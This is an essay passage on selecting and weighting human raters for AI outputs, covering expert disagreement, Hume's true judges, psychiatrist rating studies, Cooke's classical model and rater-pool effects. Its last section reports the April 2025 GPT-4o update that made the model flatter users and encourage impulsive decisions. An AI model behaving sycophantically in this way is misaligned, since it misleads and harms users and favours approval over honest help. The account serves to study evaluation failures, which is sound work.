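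The style comparisons suggest that fine-tuning really improved the writing. Experts compared the imitations with the author's own passage and judged the fine-tuned model's closer than a trained writer's 74% of the time. Hiding the signs of AI would not be enough to make a passage sound more like Junot Díaz than a trained writer's attempt does. In one example, a prompted model produced ornate prose unlike Díaz's, whereas the fine-tuned model used Spanish slang and wry humour, which the experts enjoyed. General readers' preference on quality also rose, from at most 62% for any prompted model to 70% for the fine-tuned one, although they had never penalised text for looking machine-made. Part of the gain may come from a final step in which GPT-4o corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned passages.

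Researchers could separate the explanations by adding harmless signs of AI writing to the fine-tuned passages, or removing them from the prompted ones, and asking new experts to judge both versions. They could also randomly label passages as written by a person or a machine. Recognising AI would be enough to explain the reversal if false labels shifted verdicts about as much as fine-tuning did, but not if experts still preferred the fine-tuned passages under every label.

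New experts would also solve the problem that these judges were the AI's competitors. The researchers never told them who had written a passage, but some may have tried to guess. One said later that "you want to always be picking the person". Loyalty to fellow writers could have inflated the 82.7%, though it can't explain why the same people went on to prefer the fine-tuned AI. Their schooling may also partly explain why they agreed. One of them compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American writing programmes, and people who have learned the same rules tend to notice the same violations.

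### Hume's true judges

Philosophers have long argued about whether people with trained taste deserve more authority than others. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to reconcile two common beliefs. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, so nobody's feeling can be mistaken. The other is that some comparisons are absurd, such as calling the poet John Ogilby Milton's equal, which Hume likened to thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife.

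Hume's solution was to treat the joint verdict of "true judges" as the standard. As Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, summarises the essay, such judges have five marks:

- delicacy of taste, which lets them notice and respond to small qualities in a work
- practice with the kind of art in question
- experience of comparing good works with worse ones
- freedom from prejudice, including the ability to take the viewpoint of the intended audience
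- good sense, which they need to follow how the parts of a work serve its purpose

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, apart from a slight taste of leather according to one and of iron according to the other. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

The key proves that both men had perceived something real, but not that the wine was good or that a trace of leather made it worse. Expert judgments of prose also combine a perception with an evaluation. Anyone can check whether the Ernaux imitation explains the class difference more than once, but no outside fact settles whether the repetition spoils the passage.

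### The charge of circularity

Hume's critics accuse him of arguing in a circle. In a version Windsor takes from the philosopher Peter Kivy, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. A developer can reason in the same circle by choosing raters because they prefer good essays, then defining good essays as whatever those raters prefer.

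Kivy replied that we can recognise some of the marks of a good critic without knowing which art is good. For example, logic problems can test good sense, and we can look for prejudice by checking whether a critic ignores relevant facts. Kivy thought that only practice and comparison depended on already knowing which works were good. Windsor argues that delicacy does too. If delicacy were only sharp perception, something like the key in the barrel could confirm it. But Hume's delicate judge must also feel pleasure or displeasure at the right qualities, and nothing like the key can show which feelings are right.

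Another philosopher, Jeffrey Wieand, pointed out that the verdicts of true judges might determine what is beautiful even if we could not find those judges. Windsor answers that such a standard would be useless in practice and that we would have no reason to believe it existed.

Windsor's own solution is the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers in Paris and London 2,000 years later, despite great changes in religion, government and language. Such long admiration identifies some good works without relying on any critic's verdict. From those works we can draw general rules about what pleases, and use the rules to find out whose taste is more delicate. Hume describes how this might work on a stubborn critic. We show the critic a clear example of some principle, which the critic accepts, and then show that the same principle applies to a passage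 that didn't move the critic.

This breaks the circle only if a work's survival does not depend on critics. Hume believed that authority and prejudice could make a bad poet fashionable only for a while. But teachers and publishers decide which old books people read, so a work may survive partly because earlier judges had prestige. The test is also too slow for a story a model has just written. A developer could test raters on old works and then trust them with new ones, but that assumes their skill carries over. Famous passages are also awkward to use as test material. The researchers behind the imitation contest left out the authors' original passages because judges might have recognised them or found them online.

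### Why follow a better judge?

In 2002 the American philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why, even if we could identify Hume's true judges, anyone else should care what they prefer. Someone who already enjoys undemanding thrillers is not obviously making a mistake by ignoring people who enjoy Milton.

Levinson appeals to the reader's own interests. Works that have lasted across centuries and cultures have shown they can give unusually rewarding experiences, so critics who respond fully to them are good guides to other works that can do the same, including ones we haven't tried. Hume similarly noticed that many people have only a faint sense of beauty when left to themselves, but can enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out.

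This answer gives critics authority only if readers benefit from following them, and researchers could test whether they do. They could show general readers the experts' comments on a passage, then ask again a month later which passage they would rather read. The judge who disliked the long sentences might come to enjoy them after learning what Wallace was doing. If not, Levinson's argument would give that reader little reason to defer. Even a successful lesson takes effort and may spoil books the reader used to like. Hume admitted that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner, though he thought delicate taste in art was always worth having.

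Levinson's question is fairly easy to answer for medical advice. A patient with no interest in pharmacology still wants to avoid a dangerous combination of drugs, and the pharmacist shares that goal and knows how to achieve it. With stories, the expert and the reader may want different things, and the expert's greater skill doesn't show that the reader should want what the expert wants.

### A museum's name

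Freedom from prejudice is the easiest mark to test by experiment. In *Scientist explains prestige-biased learning*, Dolan (2017) interviewed Jan Verpooten, who ran two experiments on this with Siegfried Dewitte. They took plain photographs of women's expressionless faces from earlier research on attractiveness and presented them as art. In the first experiment, 151 students preferred the portraits of more attractive faces. The second compared 106 artists, curators and other art professionals with 87 lay people, and some of the photographs carried a false credit to New York's Museum of Modern Art.

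Lay people again preferred attractive faces, and the museum's name made no difference to their ratings. The professionals tended to prefer less attractive faces and rated a photograph higher when it carried the museum's name. They were also no better than lay people at telling the false artworks from genuine ones in the museum's collection.

The professionals may have been right to treat the museum's credit as evidence of a picture's quality, since curators at a great museum reject far more than they accept. Lay people may have ignored the credit only because the museum meant less to them. But someone who asks a professional for a verdict usually wants an opinion independent of the museum's. Raters who know that an output came from a famous AI model may defer to the name in the same way, which is a good reason to hide its source.

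Verpooten, who has trained as an artist, did not intend to mock the art world. He warns that the experiments tested only facial beauty and can't show whether reliance on prestige caused modern art to move away from what most people find attractive. The professionals' preference for plainer faces might reflect a considered view that art should do more than please the eye, so only the effect of the false credit is clear evidence of bias.

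### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Experts may disagree even when they don't know the source. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages about mental health, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists practised with the scale in a 90-minute session, then worked separately without knowing which model had written each reply. They scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria.

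The researchers measured agreement with an *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC:

ICC = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters' averages + remaining variation)

A coefficient of 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies. The researchers used a convention that rates anything below 0.40 as poor.

| Criterion | ICC | Average from psychiatrist A | From B | From C |
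|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
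| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues also compared topics by measuring the average distance between a psychiatrist's score and the mean of all three psychiatrists' scores. It was 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The paper's summary lists suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, although its figures show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations than about suicide. Ratings were among the least reliable on these topics, where a developer would most want them to be reliable.

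These coefficients overstate the disagreement for some purposes, because they count differences in strictness. Suppose one rater gives three replies 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 1, 2 and 3. They rank the replies identically, but the variance is 1 between replies and 2 between raters, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. Developers using RLHF usually ask raters to choose between replies, and these two would make the same choices.

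The coefficient also falls when the items are similar, as with competition wines. All three psychiatrists gave averages close to 4 or higher on the two harm criteria, so most of the replies were probably fairly safe and differed little on those criteria.

### Clinical philosophies or an unclear scale

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that they held different but coherent clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help. Psychiatrist C stressed how much users differ in culture and circumstances. On this view, more practice with the scale would have produced agreement only if at least one of them gave up a defensible belief about good care.

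The best evidence comes from the scores for boundaries, a criterion that covers how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI and when it recommends professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Tiredness or carelessness wouldn't produce that pattern. C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

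However, the scale could have produced much of this gap. It defines a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 3 requires a partial disclaimer, and a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep and sensibly recommends a doctor fits none of these. C may have given such a reply a 2 for the missing disclaimer, and A a 4 for the good advice. The researchers could have asked separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help, and whether it needs to do both. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on the first two questions, and any disagreement on the last would have been much better evidence that their values differ.

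Some of the statistics support less than the paper suggests. When A gave a reply a 4, C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so C's score hardly depended on A's. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was negative for this criterion, which the paper interprets as some raters systematically scoring low when another scored high. But alpha compares disagreement about the same reply with the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled. If A always gave 4 and C always gave 2, they would differ on every reply, while shuffled scores would sometimes match, so alpha would be negative even though neither rater's scores depended on the replies.

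The paper also misreads its own harm scale. A 5 on that scale means no foreseeable harm, but the paper treats C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger in the replies, and as part of a consistently strict outlook. Of the three psychiatrists, C gave the replies the best ratings for safety and the worst for empathy and setting boundaries. These ratings may still reflect a coherent view, but not the one the paper describes.

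A more basic difficulty is that each philosophy had only one representative on the panel of three, so we can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that person's strictness, training or reading of the instructions. To do that, the researchers would need several psychiatrists of each philosophy, and would have to show that those who shared a philosophy agreed more with each other than with the rest. They would also need repeat ratings. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, so we don't know how often any of them would rate the same reply differently a second time.

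Some apparent differences in values may also be disagreements about facts. B believed that a safe but cold reply makes people close the chat and not try again. A worried that reassurance might delay treatment for years. A study that followed users could test both predictions. If all three psychiatrists saw the results and still disagreed, for instance about how many people a chatbot may put off to prevent one from relying on it too much, their values would differ.

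The study shows that qualified experts can apply systematically different standards to the same replies. It makes it plausible that their values conflict, especially about disclaimers, but doesn't show how much of their disagreement comes from that conflict.

### When an average hides a decision

Averaging is sound when raters are trying to estimate the same thing and their errors are unrelated, as when three psychiatrists share a standard for active listening and differ only because of lapses in attention. If some raters are consistently stricter than others, the developer can adjust for that or ask for comparisons instead of scores. If some raters are more competent than others, a plain average wastes the better raters' knowledge, but they are all still trying to estimate the same thing.

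Where standards differ, the average may not describe anything. Suppose a reply has no disclaimer, and psychiatrist A gives it a 4 for boundaries while psychiatrist C gives it a 2. The mean is 3, which on this scale means the reply has a partial disclaimer, though it has none and neither psychiatrist believes it does.

Majority votes have a related problem. Suppose three experts rank a cautious reply, a warm reply and a practical reply:

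| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Cautious | Warm | Practical |
| Expert 2 | Warm | Practical | Cautious |
| Expert 3 | Practical | Cautious | Warm |

Two of the three experts prefer the cautious reply to the warm one, two prefer the warm reply to the practical one, and two prefer the practical reply to the cautious one, so no reply beats both of the others. A standard reward model trained on these votes would give all three replies the same score and predict an even split for every pair, although each vote was two to one. The scores would not show the developer that the experts disagreed about the purpose of a good reply.

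The choice of raters can also settle the outcome before anyone votes. If two psychiatrists on a panel of three share A's view of disclaimers, the majority will accept replies without them. If the developer replaces one of those two with someone who shares C's view, the majority will reject the same replies, even though neither the replies nor their effects on users have changed. Hiring more raters would make the result more stable, but it would still depend on how many the developer hired who held each view.

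A developer therefore needs to decide the question of values openly before it combines the scores. It might require every reply about suicide to say that it comes from an AI, or only to refer the user to human help. The psychiatrists could then judge how well each reply follows that rule. Patients and their families may deserve as much say in the rule as psychiatrists. Whoever sets the rule can explain the reasons for it and change it if it does harm. If the developer instead averages the scores without deciding the question, it has still chosen a policy, but a user harmed by that policy will have trouble finding anyone who knowingly made the choice.

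## Choosing and weighting raters

A developer that has decided how a chatbot should answer people in distress still needs raters who can tell whether a reply does what it should. The staff who hire those raters may know little about psychiatry, so they have to choose people to make judgments that the staff can't make or check themselves. Socrates raises a similar problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

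### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examines how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice can't settle the dispute directly but may have five kinds of evidence about the experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their past records.

Most of an expert's argument rests on claims that only someone in the field can check. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not, and Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because practised debaters and coached witnesses give them too. A developer that asks applicants to explain their sample ratings also faces the problem that a language model can write the explanations for them.

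Agreement among other experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. In terms of the approval ratio used earlier, a second expert's approval multiplies the odds that an output is right by

chance that the second approves, given that the first has approved and the output is right / chance that the second approves, given that the first has approved and the output is wrong

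Suppose two experts each approve 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and half of all outputs are right. One approval raises the chance that an output is right to 82%. If the experts' errors are unrelated, a second approval multiplies the odds by another 4.5 and raises the chance to 95%. If the second expert copies the first, the chance stays at 82%. It also stays at 82% if the second expert goes along with the first's approvals only 80% of the time, provided that rate is the same for right and wrong outputs.

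Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university or professional body certifies people who have learned the methods and beliefs its members consider essential, so if those members are mistaken, the certificate may only show that the holder has learned their mistakes.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But both experts in a dispute may have something to gain, and a whole field may share a bias that outsiders can't see, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding.

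A past record is potentially the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but anyone there on the day can check an astronomer's prediction. Someone who repeatedly gets such answers right, especially when there are many possible answers, probably knows something that others don't. A novice can then extend some trust to people whom the proven expert has trained or recommends. But novices can seldom get these records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often each expert witness has been right.

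### When only an expert can recognise an expert

An expert's track record is useful to a novice only if the novice can recognise success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field *obvious* if it produces results that an ordinary adult can judge. If a car that wouldn't start this morning now starts, the mechanic probably knows something about cars. In *subtle* fields, such as number theory, only people with expertise can tell good work from nonsense. Some subtle fields are connected to obvious ones. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work.

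Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if outsiders cannot judge its results and it is not connected to a field whose results they can judge. Morality and the appreciation of art are plausible examples. Experts in such a field can still help one another, but a novice has no dependable way to find them. Someone with flawed judgment will tend to choose advisers with the same flaws, whose advice then reinforces the mistake. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and points out that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

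A developer hiring raters for fiction could mistake shared taste for good judgment. If its staff like ornate prose, they will probably consider applicants who praise it to be more perceptive. Those raters will reward ornate stories, the model will write more of them, and the staff will be pleased with both the model and the raters. By contrast, a developer that hires bad raters for code can find out by running the programs.

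Fields can be more or less isolated, and one output may involve several of them. Nguyen observes that checking an accountant's work takes only some algebra. A reply to a distressed user may mention a drug interaction, which raters can confirm in a reference book, but they can't assess the reply's tone that way. Testing raters on drug interactions would show whose medical knowledge to trust, but not whose judgment of tone.

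### Reputation and accuracy

An employer with no record to consult is likely to rely on credentials and reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, measured how well these predict accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology, ranging from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on factual questions from their field. They then answered five to ten of these questions.

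Participants largely agreed about who would do well. In each workshop, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even where most of them had only just met and had heard about a minute on each person's career. The ratings also tended to rise with years of experience, but they were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues compared status with accuracy in each workshop before and after a group discussion, and none of the 12 correlations was statistically significant.

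Status may still help predict accuracy. The workshops were so small that a correlation had to reach between 0.4 and 0.55 to be statistically significant, and nine of the 12 correlations were positive, with better-regarded people tending to be more accurate. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, was just under 0.2 both before and after discussion. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because five to ten questions measure a person's accuracy imprecisely. Still, a developer that hired the most respected applicants would often miss the most accurate ones. In most of the workshops, the average of everyone's final answers did at least as well as the most highly regarded person.

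Other studies have found that different credentials matter. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of natural resource management with 76 participants, title, age and type of employer made no clear difference to performance, but people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, and those with little work experience 73%. Qualifications and self-confidence were significantly related to accuracy, but length of experience was not. A developer therefore can't assume that a credential that predicts better judgment in one field will do so in another.

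### What changes with the pool of raters

If crowd workers and experts gave the same verdicts, developers could hire whichever group was cheaper. Jha, an independent researcher, compared the two groups in *Whose Gold?* (2026) by reanalysing MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each pair of answers. Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts.

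The experts and crowd workers named opposite winners on 9.2% of these comparisons. On another 14.4%, one group named a winner and the other called a tie. Yet both groups' verdicts produced the same ranking of the six models. Jha found much the same in a smaller collection, MT-Bench, which has verdicts from the benchmark's own authors and from recruited experts. Those two groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of comparisons, and their verdicts also produced identical rankings of six models.

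The rankings matched because most of the differences cancelled out. A model that lost some comparisons when the experts judged them won others, so switching groups changed no model's win rate by more than about 3 percentage points. But leaderboards with more models usually have smaller gaps between neighbours. If ten models were evenly spread over the same range of win rates, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart, and by Jha's estimate of the typical shift each neighbouring pair would have about a 19.9% chance of changing places. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs does so is roughly

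1 − (1 − 0.199)⁹ = 0.86

Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching rater groups would change a ten-model ranking. For six evenly spaced models, the same method gives 28%. When Jha repeatedly resampled the real data for six models, the two groups' rankings also differed 28% of the time. This match is weak support for the method because the real models were not evenly spaced. The closest two were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha's method gives that pair alone a 38% chance of changing places, so it should give the real ranking at least a 38% chance of changing. The 86% is therefore a rough estimate, although a ranking clearly becomes easier to change as more models fall within the same range.

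A reward model learns from individual verdicts rather than the final ranking, so the choice of raters could affect training even when it leaves a leaderboard unchanged. Jha thinks this is likely but did not train a reward model to test it. It is also unclear how many of the reversals reflect expertise. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all comparisons, counting cases where only one saw a tie. A second pair of experts might therefore have reversed some of the first pair's verdicts too, but two experts per comparison are too few to show how often. There is also no ground truth to show which group was right.

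Jha also had three AI models judge a sample of the comparisons. All three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who reports that its AI judge agrees with people therefore needs to say whether those people are experts or crowd workers. This leaning was small compared with the effect of answer order. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons.

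### Cooke's classical model

Since status is a weak guide, Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate people is to test them. The best-known method for turning test results into weights is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It relies on *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. The experts answer these along with the questions the organiser wants answered. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure.

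For each question, the expert gives three figures, which should be values that the expert thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value. For example, an expert asked how many of 1,000 AI-written tax returns contain an error might answer 40, 70 and 120. The figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values will fall into these intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

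After M seed questions, the organiser calculates the share s of true values that fell into each interval and compares it with the expected share p:

D = 2M × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

D is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The organiser looks it up in a standard statistical distribution, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, three experts might do as follows:

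| | Below lowest figure | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest figure | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| Expert C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

For expert A, the calculation is

D = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.45)] = 20 × (0.139 − 0.094) = 0.89

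A's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, since the number of true values in each interval must be a whole number. C is badly overconfident, because the true value fell outside C's range six times instead of about once.

The difference between A's and B's scores means very little. In Hanea and Nane's example, B's estimates match A's except for the middle figures on four questions, which B got exactly right. The method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval, so these exact answers lowered B's score. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good calibration and ignoring small differences.

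An expert could get a good calibration score by always giving enormous ranges. If all ten true values fell inside them, five on each side of the middle figure, the score would still be 0.55. The model therefore also gives each expert an *information score*, which is higher when the estimates are more specific:

information = the sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the plausible range that an interval covers. The plausible range usually runs from slightly below the lowest figure anyone gave to slightly above the highest, but for a percentage it can be 0 to 100. On that range, estimates of 30%, 50% and 70% score 0.55, while 40%, 50% and 60% score 1.15. The organiser averages the scores over all the questions.

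An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Suppose the information scores are 0.55 for A, 1.15 for B and 2.00 for C:

| | Calibration × information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.457 | 50% |
| Expert B | 0.39 × 1.15 = 0.449 | 49% |
| Expert C | 0.0018 × 2.00 = 0.004 | 0.4% |

C gave the most specific estimates but gets almost no weight because they were so often wrong. B's more specific estimates make up for a lower calibration score. The organiser then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions of interest. The organiser may also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff, often choosing the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

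### Does the weighting work?

Most experts need some correction. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of the 322 experts in pre-2006 studies from a Delft University of Technology collection had calibration scores below 0.05. Combining experts' judgments helped a great deal, even with equal weights. Among 63 studies from the collection that used at least ten seed questions, Cooke's weights gave clearly better calibration than equal weights in 51%, about the same in 41% and worse in 8%. They also gave more specific forecasts in the vast majority of studies.

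These comparisons are biased towards Cooke's method because they use the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Hanea and Nane report the same conclusion from tests on questions not used to set the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found a 43% improvement in single best estimates when they weighted experts by performance, compared with 29% for equal weights. But Hanea and Nane note that equal weights often do well for best estimates, and that performance weights have a clearer advantage when the organiser needs to know how uncertain the answer is.

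The weights also depend on the assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real ones, but skill may not carry over even between closely related tasks. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating individual quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities depended on one another. They therefore recommend asking the seed questions in exactly the same form as the real ones.

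Ten questions are also very few. The chi-square distribution is only a rough approximation for such a small test, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions, although Cooke originally suggested eight to ten. The calibration score is also an awkward weight, because it measures how plausible it is that an expert is perfectly calibrated rather than how close the expert comes to perfect calibration. If every expert does badly, nearly all the weight may go to the one who does least badly. In that case, equal weights seem to work much better.

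The information score can also be as high for a wide range of estimates as for a narrow one. Estimates of 15%, 17% and 75% score the same as 40%, 50% and 60%, although the first range is three times as wide, because the first set puts a great deal of probability between 15% and 17%.

### Weighting approvals and rejections

Raters usually approve, reject or compare AI outputs rather than estimate quantities. Cooke also proposed a version of the model for questions like these, but few people have used it, and it needs many more seed questions. A simpler method is to measure how often each rater approves right and wrong seed items, then multiply the resulting ratios.

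Take the expert and the novice from the earlier example, who both approve 90% of right outputs but approve 20% and 80% of wrong ones. Suppose the expert rejects an output and three such novices approve it. A majority vote approves it by three to one. But the expert rejects 10% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones, so this rejection multiplies the odds that the output is right by 0.125. Each novice's approval multiplies them by only 1.125. If the odds were even to begin with and the raters' errors are unrelated, they become

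1 × 0.125 × 1.125³ = 0.18

The output has a 15% chance of being right, so the developer should side with the expert. If the novices tend to make the same mistakes, their approvals are even weaker evidence.

The developer needs many seed items to measure these rates. If the expert's true false-approval rate is 20%, a test with 20 wrong items will give a figure between 5% and 35% about 95% of the time. With 100 wrong items, the range narrows to roughly 12% to 28%. A short test can identify someone who approves everything, but it can't rank a group of fairly good raters.

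### Where seed questions for AI outputs can come from

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that come from the experts' own field and whose answers nobody knows yet but will know soon, such as a figure that an official report will publish next month. Experts can't look up or remember such answers. If no such questions are available, the organiser can use questions from the same field with known answers, or questions from a related field with forthcoming answers. Questions from a related field with known answers are the last resort. Burgman and colleagues add that organisers can use unpublished data, earlier case studies and data from other places.

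A developer could apply the same principles to AI outputs:

| Source of seed items | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that will arrive soon | A model's sales forecast for next month | Few kinds of output have a quick, clear outcome |
| Work that someone has already checked | Tax returns that auditors have examined | Raters may find the answers, and people's mistakes may differ from a model's |
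| Errors that the developer plants | An accurate summary of a contract with one clause changed | The developer can plant only errors it thinks of |
| Verdicts from a careful panel | Medical answers that several specialists studied without a time limit | The panel may be wrong |

Planted errors take little effort to make but are likely to be too easy to catch, and the fingerprint experiments suggest that much of an expert's advantage doesn't show up on easy errors. It would be better to collect wrong answers that the model actually gave, that earlier raters approved, and that a later check exposed. The developer most needs its raters to catch these errors, but they are harder to catch than most, so they would overstate how often raters approve wrong outputs in general.

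The developer also has to keep raters from recognising the seed items. Hanea and Nane describe mixing these items randomly with the real questions, which also spreads the effects of tiredness across both. Because training changes the mistakes a model makes, the developer needs new seed items for each version.

None of these sources helps much when raters judge how moving a story is. A panel could supply the answers, but then the test would measure only whether raters share the panel's taste. That may be enough if the panel represents the story's intended readers.

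### How organisations select and guide raters

The evaluation company Forum AI selects experts for its panels partly by testing them. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), every candidate works through some cases that the company has already scored and some that are ambiguous. The company looks at how thorough and disciplined the candidate's reasoning is, rather than whether the answers match its own. It favours people whose jobs expose their conclusions to challenge, such as analysts and investigators, and includes people with different viewpoints on each panel.

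The assessment resembles Goldman's evidence from arguments and has the same weakness if the people assessing the candidates can't judge the substance. Forum AI uses senior experts, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, to help define good work. Another group of experts then labels AI outputs by those standards. A senior expert settles disagreements, and a larger group votes on those where reasonable experts differ deeply.

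Two experts used these standards to rate AI answers about the news. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality and 0.72 on political neutrality. This is good agreement, but the company had revised the standards until different experts could apply them consistently, so it doesn't show that the standards identify the best answers.

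Goldfarb and colleagues also argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, which is Goldman's point about interests. But Goldfarb and colleagues have an interest too, since Forum AI benefits if people believe that AI companies need outside evaluators. This is a reason to test Forum AI's raters on questions that someone else has set, not a reason to dismiss the argument.

Some developers put more effort into controlling how raters work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI prepared data for a family of reward models. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code they were judging for correctness. They could consult other AI systems but had to make the decision themselves. These rules make a rater's existing knowledge less important, since someone who doesn't know a date can look it up,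 but they help less when the rater doesn't realise that a claim needs checking.

These annotators labelled only a small part of the data. Language models labelled much more, guided by similar examples from the human-checked set, and the final collection contained 26 million comparisons. The choice of annotators can matter a great deal here, because a language model may repeat one mistaken human verdict on many other items.

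### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how novice and expert testers disagreed about an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Before launching an update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, and had experienced staff spend time talking to the model. These expert testers knew the company's written rules for how its models should behave, and they judged partly by feel. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version.

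The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' votes can favour agreeable replies.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between the users' favourable reaction and the testers' vague doubts, and it launched the update.

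The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a brief mistake could affect many of them.

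The users knew what they liked, but someone who enjoys a reply may not notice that it has encouraged a bad decision. The testers had experience with earlier models and could compare the replies with the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI concluded that the testers had picked up on something its measurements missed, and that it should have paid more attention to their doubts.

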